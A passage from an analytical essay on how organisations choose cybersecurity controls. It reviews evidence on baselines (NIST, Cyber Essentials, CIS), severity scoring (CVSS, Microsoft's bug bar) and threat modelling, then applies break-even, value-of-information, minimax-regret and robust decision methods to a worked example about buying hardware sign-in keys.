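| Risk analysts only | 6 | 33% | $141,000 |

Some groups had so few teams that the study could easily have missed a real difference. The game may also be too simple for expertise to help.

Shreeve and colleagues report finding only one team among 208 that applied a formal risk approach. However, they had usable recordings of only eight teams, all made up of security specialists, and could not follow the reasoning of the other 200, so the result is better described as one in eight.

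That team used a list of four threats to small businesses from a talk they had heard earlier that day: phishing, insiders, ransomware and attacks that overload a system. Later they realised that an electricity company might also interest foreign governments. They worried so much about unencrypted data passing between two databases that they neglected other weaknesses, and they went bankrupt. This one failure is weak evidence about formal methods in general, and the team's list did not quantify risk because it gave no probabilities.

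The other recorded teams mostly started with familiar products. One player said, "But you've got to have a Firewall, haven't you?" All 208 teams eventually bought firewalls for both sites, usually in the first two rounds. Most of the recorded teams never asked whether a firewall would protect this particular company, though buying one was not necessarily a mistake, since the game penalised teams that went without.

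A related study, *So if Mr Blue Head here clicks the link* (Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues, 2020), examined players' reasoning more closely, using recordings of 12 teams playing an earlier version of the game. Four teams were made up of security experts, four of computer scientists and four of managers. About 11% of the conversation concerned risk. Players discussed weaknesses more than twice as often as either attackers or consequences, and nobody used a numerical measure of risk. The researchers did not count mentions of likelihood separately, so players may have discussed it in words. One player suggested considering the consequences, cost and probability of each attack before deciding.

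The players sometimes started with a danger and looked for a control, and sometimes started with a control and asked what it would prevent. The best team, a group of IT engineers, relied more on the second approach. But the researchers found no clear link between how teams thought about risk and how well they scored, and both the best and worst teams discussed risk at length.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing methods by their results, but it is not a fair test of quantification. No team tried to quantify risk, the organisers had fixed the attacks in advance, and players had no record of past incidents from which to estimate how often each attack would occur.

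### Whether common practice is good practice

Experienced security chiefs seldom quantify risk, but this would show that they don't need to only if they had found that numbers made no difference to their choices. The analyst who patched the flawed code without investigating did not need a number. But the chief who wanted the expected value of an earlier fix could not get it, and a chief whose leaders fund compliance first has little reason to estimate losses, however useful the estimate might be.

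People may also use a method because it is the one they learned. Shreeve and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained 25 staff at New York City's Cyber Command in threat modelling, a structured way of analysing threats. Afterwards, 20 of them used it in their work. If training can change what people do this much, their existing habits are weak evidence of what works best.

The executives' confidence does not prove that they chose well. In the 2015 study, 46% of them thought their own organisation spent about the right amount on security, but only 7% thought their peers did. Moore and colleagues noticed that executives trusted their frameworks while serious breaches continued, and suspected overconfidence in measures of process. But breaches could continue even if the executives had chosen well, because the best affordable controls would still leave some risk.

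The interviews show that large organisations can run security programmes with very few loss estimates, but not whether those organisations lose more or less than they would with better estimates, because none of the researchers compared the two. Researchers could test this directly by giving some firms loss estimates before they choose their controls, withholding them from similar firms, and comparing what each group buys and later loses. With a large group of firms, this might produce an answer within a few years for common incidents such as account takeovers, though not for rare disasters.

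## Choosing controls by baselines, severity classes and threat modelling

A firm can choose security controls without forecasting its own losses. It can follow a published baseline, sort its flaws into severity classes, search its own design for things that could go wrong, or match what comparable firms do. These methods all still depend on the recommended controls working, as loss estimates do.

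### Baselines

NIST's *SP 800-53B* has three security baselines for US federal systems, for low, moderate and high impact. To choose one, an agency rates the harm from losing each of a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The highest of the three ratings sets the level for the whole system, under the "high water mark" rule quoted in *Selecting security control baselines*, a repost of older NIST text. Suppose a website publishes flood warnings. Its contents are public, so its confidentiality rating is low, but people could die if it went down, so its availability rating is high. The agency therefore starts from the high baseline.

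Likelihood does not affect this sorting. If a failure of either of two systems would do equal harm, both get the same baseline, even if criminals attack one every day and nobody has ever attacked the other.

myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists 370 entries in the high baseline. Basic management of user accounts is in all three baselines, logging out inactive users starts at the moderate level, and monitoring accounts for unusual activity is only in the high baseline. NIST calls the baselines a starting point and gives guidance on tailoring them, so an agency must still judge what to remove or add. The flood website, for example, may have little use for controls that protect secrets.

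The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme is much shorter. It certifies organisations of any size against five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. Some government contracts require the certificate. Since April 2026, an applicant automatically fails if it has not turned on multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity besides the password, for every cloud service that offers it, even if it costs extra. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, announced the change in its *Important Update*. Applicants must also install high-risk and critical security updates within 14 days of release, according to ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials*.

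If the firm choosing sign-in keys wants this certificate and uses cloud email, it needs a second factor however few account takeovers it expects. An authenticator app on employees' phones would also meet the requirement, so the baseline doesn't determine whether the firm should spend $60,000 a year on hardware keys.

The CIS Controls, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), are a longer list for organisations in general. *A Critical View on CIS Controls* (Groš, 2019) counted 20 controls and 171 sub-controls in that year's version. CIS wanted to help people overwhelmed by too much security advice, which it calls the "fog of more". It divides the list into three implementation groups, so the smallest organisations need only the first.

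Even this was too much for most local governments in Indiana, according to CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*. CACR, a research centre at Indiana University, looked for studies that identified a few powerful controls and rejected those with no published method. Three studies remained, from CIS, Microsoft and Australia's signals intelligence agency. CACR gave each CIS safeguard a point for every study it appeared in and focused its assessments on the 12 with the most points. Three of the 12 require MFA, for outside-facing applications, remote access and administrators' accounts.

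### Severity scores

Baselines specify the protection an organisation should have in place, while severity classes help it decide what to do about individual software flaws. The best-known system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The 14-day deadline in Cyber Essentials covers flaws that score 7 or more.

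CVSS belongs to FIRST, a nonprofit that supports incident response teams, although SC Media's report of Shostack's talk credits it to NIST. NIST publishes CVSS scores in its National Vulnerability Database, and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* contains the sentence Shostack quoted, "CVSS is not a measure of risk." FIRST agrees. According to its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the base score covers only a flaw's permanent features, such as whether an attacker needs a user's help, and leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and what the affected system does. FIRST considers a score that includes both "much closer" to risk, but each organisation has to add this information itself, because NIST supplies only base scores.

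The scores come from expert opinion. FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of features into 270 sets, then repeatedly asked experts which of two sets was more severe. It ranked the sets with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rank players. Five of the group's 30-plus members then marked where they would put the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and FIRST averaged their answers. A score of 8 therefore does not mean twice the harm of a score of 4.

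When a software company announces a flaw without giving details, NIST assumes the worst and scores it 10. A team that always fixes the highest score first would work on that flaw before one rated 8.8 that criminals were already using. Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, cite research that only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited, so a duty to patch all of them quickly would waste effort. They think a duty to patch only the severe ones would also have been inefficient, because the usual measure of severity was flawed. They prefer the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a US government list of flaws that attackers have used. A firm that patches the listed flaws first uses evidence about likelihood without having to estimate a probability.

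### Microsoft's bug bar

Microsoft once scored security bugs with a method called DREAD, in which the person reporting a bug rated it from 1 to 10 on five questions and averaged the answers. Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, explains why the company dropped it. In his example, a developer and a tester find the same flaw, which lets an attacker read and alter a database through an administrators' page:

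| | Developer | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | 5 | 10 |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 10 |
| Exploitability | 2 | 10 |
| Affected users | 1 | 10 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 3.8 | 10.0 |

The developer thinks an attack would take expert knowledge, while the tester knows of tools that automate it. They describe the damage in the same words but score it differently. If the developer had reported the bug first, the company might have released the product without fixing it.

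Microsoft replaced the scores with a "bug bar", a table that assigns a severity class according to what a flaw allows and who can use it. These are some of the entries for servers in Sullivan's sample:

| What an attacker can do | Who can do it | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Run any program | Anyone who can reach the server | Critical |
| Run any program | A remote user who has signed in | Important |
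| Shut the server down until someone restarts it | A user who has signed in | Moderate |
| Read random data | Anyone | Low |

Microsoft then uses the severity class to help decide whether to issue a security update. According to The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018), Microsoft issues one if the flaw breaks a security boundary or feature it has promised to defend and is rated critical or important. Otherwise, it normally just considers a fix for the next version.

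Sullivan argues that a team deciding whether to fix a security bug should ignore how much retesting the fix requires and how close the release is, because attackers don't care about either. His software template lets a team raise a bug's severity above the class in the table but not lower it. Shostack also praises bug bars, but he wants teams to consider the cost of a fix. Sullivan's rule is useful when a team under pressure to release might find reasons to skip an inconvenient fix. SAFECode (2018), an industry association, recommends preparing a bug bar for this situation, when someone finds a bug late or the fix needs a lot of testing. But Sullivan's rule would be a poor guide for the payroll company, whose fix would cost its customers $8 million.

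Sullivan did not measure whether the bug bar made people more consistent. His two colleagues could still disagree, but they would be arguing about one fact instead of five scores. Microsoft's current table for Windows rates lasting changes to a database as important if an attacker can make them in "a common or default scenario" and moderate if they require "a specific scenario". The developer could argue that an administrators' page with no links to it is a specific scenario. If he won, the flaw would be rated moderate and would not get a security update.

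SC Media's report contrasts the bug bar with risk because the bug bar sorts problems by severity, not likelihood. This is largely true for Windows, where a flaw's rating in the table depends partly on whether the user sees a warning, but not on how likely the user is to click through it. For online services and AI systems, Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. Even in the Windows table, a flaw that anyone can use ranks above one that requires an account, presumably in part because more people could exploit it.

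### Threat modelling

A firm can also look for controls by examining its own system. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* reduces this to four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

The firm choosing sign-in keys might start by mapping every route into a staff account: the sign-in page, an old mail program that accepts only a password, and the help desk, which resets accounts by phone. A criminal could capture a password on a fake page and use it on the sign-in page or in the mail program, or could call the help desk and pretend to be an employee. The firm could then require keys on the sign-in page, turn off the old program and have the help desk call employees back on a known number. It could check its work by trying to get into a test account by each route without a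 key. The loss calculation for the keys would not have revealed that criminals could avoid them by using the old mail program.

The questions leave out who might attack and what they would want. According to SC Media, Shostack said that asking this had not worked, because the answers were unpredictable and led people back to quantifying risk.

Threat modelling produces a list of possible fixes but doesn't rank them. This is not a problem when the fixes are easy, and Shostack + Friends Blog gives the example of encrypting network traffic, which engineers do as a matter of course. Ranking matters more when the team cannot remove the danger or has more work than time. A post on the blog Idoneous Security (2011) describes a business that insists on connecting to another company's network, whatever the security team thinks of that company, so the team has to decide how much extra protection the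 connection needs. The post praises Shostack's card game for finding threats, but says that the bugs it turned up in an existing application still needed sorting, partly by probability.

A team could sort the list with a bug bar or by the cost of each fix. Shostack suggests rough "T-shirt sizes", and on the Shostack + Friends Blog he mentions a variant with the labels "possible, plausible, probable". Those labels are estimates of likelihood, though they needn't take long to make.

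### Due diligence

Parker wanted firms to choose controls that would demonstrate their diligence. He thought a firm should find out what others in similar circumstances do, then improve on it. It should exceed the requirements of standards and law, and use both well-known good controls and new, more powerful ones. He also wanted security to be ethical and to help the business compete. Under his rule, the imaginary firm would ask similar firms how their staff sign in. If most used a code from a phone app, it could do better by using hardware keys.

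A firm can find out what other firms do more easily than it can predict how often criminals will attack. Following Parker's rule also gives the firm a defence if someone later accuses it of negligence. But other firms may have chosen badly, and a firm that copies them repeats their mistakes. Firms also can't all do better than average. If they all tried, the standard would keep rising, even if the extra controls didn't prevent enough harm to justify their cost. The rule sets only a minimum, so a firm needs something else, such as its budget, to decide when to stop adding controls.

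### The case for common norms

Shostack claims that almost half of firms would set too lax a limit on phishing-test failures and the rest too strict a one. This assumes that one limit is right for every firm and that firms' guesses centre on it. If the right limit instead varies between firms, and also follows a normal curve, a common limit set at the average would be too lax for half of them and too strict for the other half. Those proportions are no better than when firms guess their own limits, so the two approaches should be compared by how far they leave firms from the limits that are right for them.

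Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the right limits across firms, and *σ* the standard deviation of the errors that firms make when they set their own. Let *b* be the distance between the common limit and the average right one. If firms' errors average zero, the mean squared error is σ² when they choose for themselves and τ² + b² under the common limit. The common limit is therefore more accurate when:

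τ² + b² < σ²

Suppose the right limits vary across firms by 2 percentage points, the common limit is off by 1, and firms' own guesses are off by 4. The mean squared error is then 5 with the norm (2² + 1²) and 16 without it (4²). If firms could guess to within 2 points, the error without the norm would be 4, and they should choose for themselves. Shostack's argument is strongest where firms are similar but guess badly.

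Phishing tests may not be the best example, because a firm can lower its failure rate by sending fake emails that are easier to spot. A common limit therefore means little unless firms use the same test. A firm that uses hardware keys can also tolerate more failures than one that relies on passwords, since a captured password does less damage. Sorting firms or systems into classes, as NIST does with three impact levels and CIS with three implementation groups, reduces such differences. A common answer also saves each firm the work of finding its own, so it can be worthwhile even if slightly less accurate.

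Brian Chess, co-founder of the security company Fortify, made a similar case in 2010. In Route Fifty's *Risk management*, he argued that most practitioners don't know their attackers well enough to measure the risk they accept, and lack the mathematics to combine several risks. He wanted objective standards like those for bridges. Engineers follow standards that their profession has revised after failures, rather than deciding from scratch how safe each bridge should be. Chess credited these standards with improving bridges over the past century. He expected Congress to impose security standards if industry did not produce adequate ones.

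Bridge engineers can learn from failures more easily than security teams can. *Tacoma Narrows and Security* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2016) recounts that several cameras filmed the first Tacoma Narrows bridge twisting apart in a 42-mile-an-hour wind, and that engineers still study the collapse. Companies often keep the details of a break-in confidential. Attackers also look for another weak point after one is fixed, which the wind doesn't do. Security standards therefore need to be revised more often than bridge standards, and they need more information about failures than victims now publish.

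### Whether the recommended controls work

A standard is only as good as its controls, but an earlier review by Woods and Böhme concluded that the available evidence was not enough to tell which security measures reduce harm. Woods and Seymour got further by including industry reports, which often have data on incidents and losses that academics cannot see. They gathered 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia, that compared organisations' controls with what later happened to those organisations. Because the studies measured different things, Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

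Reducing the attack surface, the parts of a system that outsiders can reach, came first. Faster patching came second. One insurer found that firms using software that no longer received updates were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. The insurance broker Marsh compared questionnaire answers about controls with cyber insurance claims. A score of 2 in its results means that firms with the control were half as likely to make a claim:

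| Control | Marsh's score |
|---|---|
| Hardening, such as turning off unneeded features | 5.58 |
| Managing privileged accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring laptops and servers | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| MFA | 1.44 |

MFA had the lowest score of the 11 controls Marsh tested. Yet Microsoft found that it reduced compromises of individual accounts by 99%, and a study of Google accounts found that device-based methods stopped 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms may apply MFA inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients may face more skilled attackers. Marsh also counted all kinds of claims, including many that no sign-in control could prevent.

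The difference matters for the sign-in keys, which the firm assumed would prevent 80% of takeovers. At Google's figure of 76%, they would save about $114,000 a year. A score of 1.44 means about 31% fewer claims. If the keys prevented only 31% of takeovers, they would save about $46,000 a year, less than they cost. Google's figure is the closer match because it concerns accounts, but the firm will get that result only if it closes the other routes into its accounts.

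These studies show correlation, and firms with a particular control may differ from the rest in other ways. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the firms that had it were probably better run. The first-place result may also partly reflect firm size, because a firm's attack surface depends partly on how large it is. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

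Insurers and security companies seldom publish their full methods, and they may not publish results that make their own products look bad. Woods and Seymour also have ties to an insurer. They are somewhat reassured that the best-performing measures were routine work by IT staff, which is hard to sell. Their evidence ends in 2023, and they warn that attackers may have changed their methods since then.

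Woods and Seymour conclude that how well a firm applies a control matters more than whether it has it, so policies that mandate particular controls are unlikely to reduce risk. They want governments to help firms run their controls well and make "risk-based decisions". However, their review includes a survey of firms in Israel in which 80% reported being victims of an attack in the past year, compared with 42% of those that had six easy controls, including MFA, a strong password policy and up-to-date systems. The firms reported both their controls and the attacks themselves, so the survey doesn't prove that the checklist worked, but it is a reason not to dismiss checklists.

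In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) examined whether the controls on the Cyber Essentials checklist could have stopped real attacks. A security services company gave them reports of 50 break-ins, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of the 45, they drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that had to combine for the attack to succeed, and marked where a control could have stopped it. In one ransomware attack, secure configuration could have blocked the attacker's misuse of Windows tools, and access control could have stopped the malware from creating new accounts.

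They found that the five controls could stop most of the attacks in their early stages. Once attackers were further inside, organisations often also needed backups, monitoring or staff training. In April 2026 the scheme recommended backups but still did not include them among the five controls, according to Industrial News' *Cyber Essentials raises bar on cyber basics*.

Badva and colleagues judged in hindsight what a control would have done, and they could not compare certified organisations with others. Their sample contained only successful attacks, so it cannot be used to estimate how many attacks the controls had already stopped. Still, real incidents are better evidence than the four invented firms and random sample of vulnerabilities used in an earlier evaluation of Cyber Essentials. That evaluation found that the controls at least partly dealt with 98.5% of the vulnerabilities affecting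 those firms. Woods and Seymour expect the real figure to be well below that, because the evaluation assumed prompt patching and because attackers choose weaknesses that suit them rather than at random.

The evidence for the CIS Controls was weaker still when Groš reviewed it in 2019. Their promoters reported that the US State Department had compared the controls with 3,085 attacks and found "remarkable alignment", and that the department had cut "vulnerability-based risk" by more than 88% across 85,000 systems. Groš could find no published data behind either claim, nor a definition of "vulnerability-based risk". The promoters also emphasised how many important organisations had helped choose the controls, which he called an appeal to authority. CIS has since answered part of this criticism, as its model was one of the three that CACR accepted as having a documented method.

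These sources disagree on which controls matter most. Faster patching is second in Woods and Seymour's ranking, but Badva and colleagues found it less prominent than earlier evaluations had, and it is not among CACR's 12 priorities. This may be partly because the sources measured different things, since CACR counted recommendations rather than incidents. Firms that patch quickly may have fewer incidents partly because their IT departments are competent in other ways. A firm can be fairly confident that closing unneeded services, patching, a second sign-in factor and backups all help, but much less confident about the order in which to adopt them.

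### The risk judgement inside a baseline

The baselines described here, like the rule "require hardware keys", contain somebody else's judgement about likelihood. Groš writes of the CIS Controls that "someone already did risk assessment for you". NIST's *Draft SP 800-53B* (2020) attributes the contents of its baselines to a review by several agencies and to continuing analysis of threats and attack data. An agency that uses these baselines considers only impact, but the people who wrote them also considered what attackers do.

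This is a problem for the claim that security can do without judgements of likelihood, but not much of one for Shostack's proposal to settle common questions once, since a national agency or an insurer can learn from thousands of organisations. People who write baselines also don't need to put a figure on each attack. They may only need to know that criminals often steal passwords and that a second factor usually stops them.

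The shared judgement can still be wrong for a particular firm. CIS warns that its list is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and tells organisations to work out what is critical to them. In 2018 it also published a risk assessment method. Groš thinks this contradicts the purpose of a ready-made list, and he expects many organisations to skip the warning and start at the top of the list. The contradiction is smaller than he suggests, because a firm can identify its most important systems without estimating how often they will be attacked. But a firm cannot tell whether a control suits it without knowing why the control is on the list. If baseline writers published the attack data behind each control, a 12-person office could check whether the control was based on attacks on organisations like its own or on multinational banks.

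## When a risk number changes the choice

A baseline often lets a firm choose between products at different prices. Cyber Essentials, for example, accepts either a phone app or a hardware key. The firm then has to decide whether to estimate its own losses. Both camps can agree that an estimate is worth making only if some plausible value would change what the firm does. Shostack advises checking this before estimating a risk, and Hubbard, the consultant who trains people to make calibrated estimates, says every measurement should serve a defined decision.

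### The break-even frequency

The break-even frequency is the yearly event rate at which the loss a control prevents, on average, equals its cost:

Break-even frequency = cost of control / (share of events prevented × mean loss per event)

The sign-in keys cost $60,000 a year. If they prevent 80% of takeovers and a takeover costs $593,000 (the mean of the analysts' distribution), they break even at 60,000 / (0.8 × 593,000), or about 0.13 takeovers a year, which is one every eight years. That is near the bottom of the analysts' 90% range of 0.1 to 0.5 a year. If one manager expects a takeover every two years and another expects one every five, they don't need to settle the disagreement, because the keys pay for themselves in both cases.

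The US Department of Homeland Security has used the same technique. Its 2010 risk lexicon, as quoted in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, describes calculating the lowest threat probability at which a security policy's benefits exceed its costs. Decision-makers then only have to judge whether the actual probability is higher. Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, report that security regulations had mostly not undergone the cost-benefit analysis normally required for major US regulations, partly because threat probabilities were so hard to estimate. They examined the assumptions implicit in the department's break-even calculations and wanted the department to move towards explicit cost-benefit analysis. The formula for the keys also relies on assumptions, because it treats the mean loss and the share of takeovers prevented as known.

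### The value of knowing the true frequency

The value of information is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn an uncertain quantity before choosing. Let *f* be the true number of takeovers a year, *C* the yearly cost of the keys, and *s* the share of takeovers prevented multiplied by the mean loss, which is about $474,000. If the firm cares only about average results, knowing *f* is worth:

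E[max(0, sf − C)] − max(0, s × E[f] − C)

Here E means the average over the analysts' distribution. The first term is the firm's average gain if it learns the true frequency before choosing, and the second is its gain if it chooses now.

On present estimates, the firm should buy the keys, for an average gain of about $60,000 a year. Learning the true takeover frequency would change that choice only if the frequency were below 0.13. The analysts' distribution gives this a 12% chance, and in those cases the keys would cost on average about $12,000 a year more than they saved. Avoiding that risk is worth about $1,500 a year, so even a perfect study of takeover rates would not be worth $5,000 unless the firm expected to use the answer for several years.

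The result is very different if the keys cost $120,000. The break-even frequency rises to about 0.25, which is almost exactly the mean of the analysts' estimates, so buying and not buying are about equally good on average. There is a 40% chance that the true frequency is higher, and in those cases the keys would save on average about $57,000 more than they cost. Knowing the frequency is now worth about $23,000 a year. The same calculation at four prices gives:

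| Yearly cost of keys | Break-even frequency | Best choice on present estimates | Chance that it is wrong | Value of knowing the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 0.06 | Buy | 0.5% | $20 |
| $60,000 | 0.13 | Buy | 12% | $1,500 |
| $120,000 | 0.25 | Nearly a tie | 40% | $23,000 |
| $240,000 | 0.51 | Don't buy | 5% | $2,800 |

Choosing a cheap, effective control doesn't require a careful estimate of how often incidents occur. The estimate matters when a control is costly or marginal, unless it costs so much that hardly any plausible frequency would justify it.

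All these figures assume that the mean loss is $593,000 and that the keys prevent 80% of takeovers, but the firm isn't sure of either number. The mean loss would have to fall by half, to about $298,000, before the $60,000 keys stopped paying for themselves, and cutting off the distribution at $2 million lowers the mean only to $437,000. Effectiveness is more worrying, because the keys need to prevent at least 40% of takeovers, and the insurance claims that Marsh analysed suggest that a badly applied second factor prevents only about 31%.

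Suppose the firm thinks there is one chance in five that the keys will prevent only 31% of takeovers, and that otherwise they will prevent 80%. It should still buy them. But learning the true share of takeovers the keys would prevent is worth about $2,700 a year, nearly twice as much as learning how often takeovers happen. The firm could learn much of this in an afternoon by trying to get into a test account through the old mail program and the help desk.

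Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, recommends that researchers who run simulations vary each assumed quantity. If the conclusion reverses within that quantity's plausible range, "that is the finding". Some conclusions hold even when several inputs are uncertain. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017) tested a model for choosing controls under such uncertainty, and a few controls consistently prevented most of the damage. The experiments did not include a full, realistic case study, so they are only mild evidence that real choices are as stable.

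A firm that could not survive a large loss should care about more than averages, which makes the value of information harder to calculate. Engineering professors Ali Abbas and Gordon Hazen distinguish the highest price worth paying for information from the increase in expected utility it brings, where utility measures how much the decision-maker values each outcome. In USC Viterbi's *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information* (2026), Abbas says that most people value a test by the increase in expected utility when they should use the price. The two are the same for a firm that cares only about average amounts of money, as in the table.

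### Hubbard's measurement inversion

Hubbard claims that organisations tend to measure the things that matter least to their decisions, which he calls the measurement inversion. A passage from his book, quoted on the blog Isegoria, describes about 20 large IT investments he had analysed by 1999. Each business case had 40 to 80 variables, such as development cost and adoption rate, and he calculated the value of information for each. For most variables, it was zero. Clients had usually never measured the variables that were worth measuring, and had spent the most time on those with little or no information value.

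In *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (2014), Hubbard reports that his firm had completed more than 80 such analyses, in fields from software to military logistics, and had found the same pattern in virtually all of them. This may be because people measure whatever is easy. Hubbard's chapter on the subject, *Quantifying the Value of Information* (O'Reilly), quotes Charles Handy's description of the "McNamara fallacy", named after the Vietnam-era US defence secretary, in which people measure what they easily can and end up treating the rest as unimportant.

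The evidence comes from Hubbard's own clients and models, and he sells the remedy. Part of the pattern may also arise because a client who has studied development costs for months is no longer very uncertain about them, so more study is worth little. If Hubbard calculated the values after clients had taken their measurements, low values for the variables they knew best would not show that they had been wrong to measure them.

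Hubbard's narrower claim is easier to accept. In a 2007 interview with Washington Technology, *How to measure everything*, he said that a business case might have dozens of variables but only a few need measuring, because the rest barely affect the decision. This is true of the $60,000 keys. Testing the help desk costs less than counting attempted takeovers and is more likely to change the choice, though a security team might naturally start with the count. By Hubbard's reasoning, most of the numbers in a typical risk register aren't worth measuring unless someone is using them to make a decision.

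### Minimax regret

Calculating the value of information requires a probability distribution, and Parker would say that nobody can defend one for rare attacks. An analyst may be willing to say only that takeovers happen somewhere between once a century and ten times a year. Minimax regret is a rule for choosing when only such a range is available. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances. The decision-maker finds each option's largest possible regret and picks the option for which it is smallest.

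For the $60,000 keys, the regrets at the two ends of the range are:

| | One takeover a century | Ten takeovers a year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the keys | $55,000 | $0 | $55,000 |
| Don't buy | $0 | $4.7 million | $4.7 million |

The firm should buy the keys, because the most it can waste is a little less than their price.

Minimax regret is less pessimistic than the older maximin rule, under which people choose the option with the best worst case. Suppose the range is instead once a century to once every five years. At the top of this range, the firm would pay about $84,000 a year with the keys, including the remaining losses, and lose about $119,000 without them. The maximin rule therefore favours buying. But the largest regret from not buying is only $35,000, against $55,000 from buying, so minimax regret favours not buying.

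*A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) applies worst-case planning and regret minimisation to a defender who must choose between encryption methods without knowing the attacker's budget. Planning for the worst case can make the defence overly cautious because it prepares for the largest imaginable budget. Minimising regret keeps the defender reasonably close to the best choice at every plausible budget.

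The main weakness of minimax regret is that its answer depends on which possibilities the analyst includes. For a choice like this one, the rule amounts to assuming the true frequency is the midpoint of the range. If the bottom of the range is one takeover a century, the firm should buy only if the top is above about 0.24 takeovers a year. An analyst who refuses to give a probability therefore still determines the decision by picking the top of the range. Anderson and Zachary (2022) make the same criticism of infrastructure planning in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, saying that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

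Anderson and Zachary also warn that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose a firm compares hardware keys with a phone app, and the total yearly cost of each, including remaining losses, depends on whether attacks are few or many:

| | Cost if attacks are few | Cost if attacks are many | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | $60,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 |
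| Phone app | $20,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Weaker app | $5,000 | $400,000 | | $300,000 |

With two options, the firm should buy the keys. If the app's supplier also offers a weaker version, the keys look worse in the case of few attacks, and the firm should switch to the original app, even though it would never choose the weaker version. Anderson and Zachary note that suppliers could exploit this when a planner chooses between their projects.

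The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) replies that this behaviour never leads anyone to pick a dominated option, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The app is a defensible choice in both comparisons. Still, a buyer who uses the rule should probably decide which options are serious before calculating regrets.

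When a choice can be divided, the option that minimizes the largest regret can be a mixture. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers a planner who does not know which of two treatments is better and can give each to part of a population. Splitting the population limits the harm from either mistake. With the range from once a century to once every five years, the firm would by the same reasoning give keys to about 39% of staff, which cuts the largest regret from $35,000 to about $21,000. This assumes that cost and protection both rise in proportion to the number of people with keys. The assumption about protection is less plausible for keys than for treating a disease, because criminals who find that some accounts need a key will try the others.

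### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making is a method for what planners call deep uncertainty, when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely future events are or how their actions lead to results. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, set out four steps:

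1. Agree on the goals, the options and what is uncertain.
2. Run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions.
3. Find the combinations of assumptions under which each option does badly.
4. Compare the options, or improve them and repeat the process.

Analysts can start with a proposed decision and work backwards to what someone would have to believe to reject it. In 2007, the US Congress had to choose between renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance and letting it lapse. Nobody could predict how often large attacks would happen, or how much a future Congress would pay to property owners who had no insurance. Analysts at RAND, a research institute, ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. They found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured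 losses that Congress would cover.

Renewal saved taxpayers money over a wide range of both. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had found the opposite because they assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say their analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but they are describing their own work, and Congress might have renewed the guarantee anyway.

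The firm can do a very small version of this for the keys without a computer. The table gives the number of takeovers a year above which they pay for themselves, under different assumptions:

| | Mean loss of $593,000 | Mean loss of $437,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keys prevent 80% of takeovers | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Keys prevent 31% of takeovers | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Someone would reject the keys only if they believed that takeovers happen less than about once every six to eight years, or that the keys will work badly and takeovers are not especially frequent. The firm can make the keys more likely to work well by turning off the old mail program and tightening help-desk resets, which may help it more than improving its forecast.

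Robust decision-making shows where each option fails, but it doesn't provide a rule for choosing when every option fails somewhere. People then have to decide which failures are plausible enough to worry about, which is again a judgement of likelihood. They can't get that likelihood by counting failures in the model. When RAND tested a Californian water agency's plan in 200 possible futures, the plan missed its cost target in nearly 120 of them. This doesn't mean it had a 60% chance of missing the target, because nobody knew how likely each future was. The results also depend on the model and the ranges analysts give it. Building a model can cost more than a small firm would spend on the control.

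The water agency reduced its failures to about 30 of the 200 cases just by planning to compare supply with demand every five years and to act if the gap grew too large. A firm could similarly start with a cheap control and decide in advance what would make it buy a stronger one. Its own record of takeovers would be slow to show that it needs the stronger control, so it should probably also watch reports from insurers or similar firms.

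### A three-layer spending model

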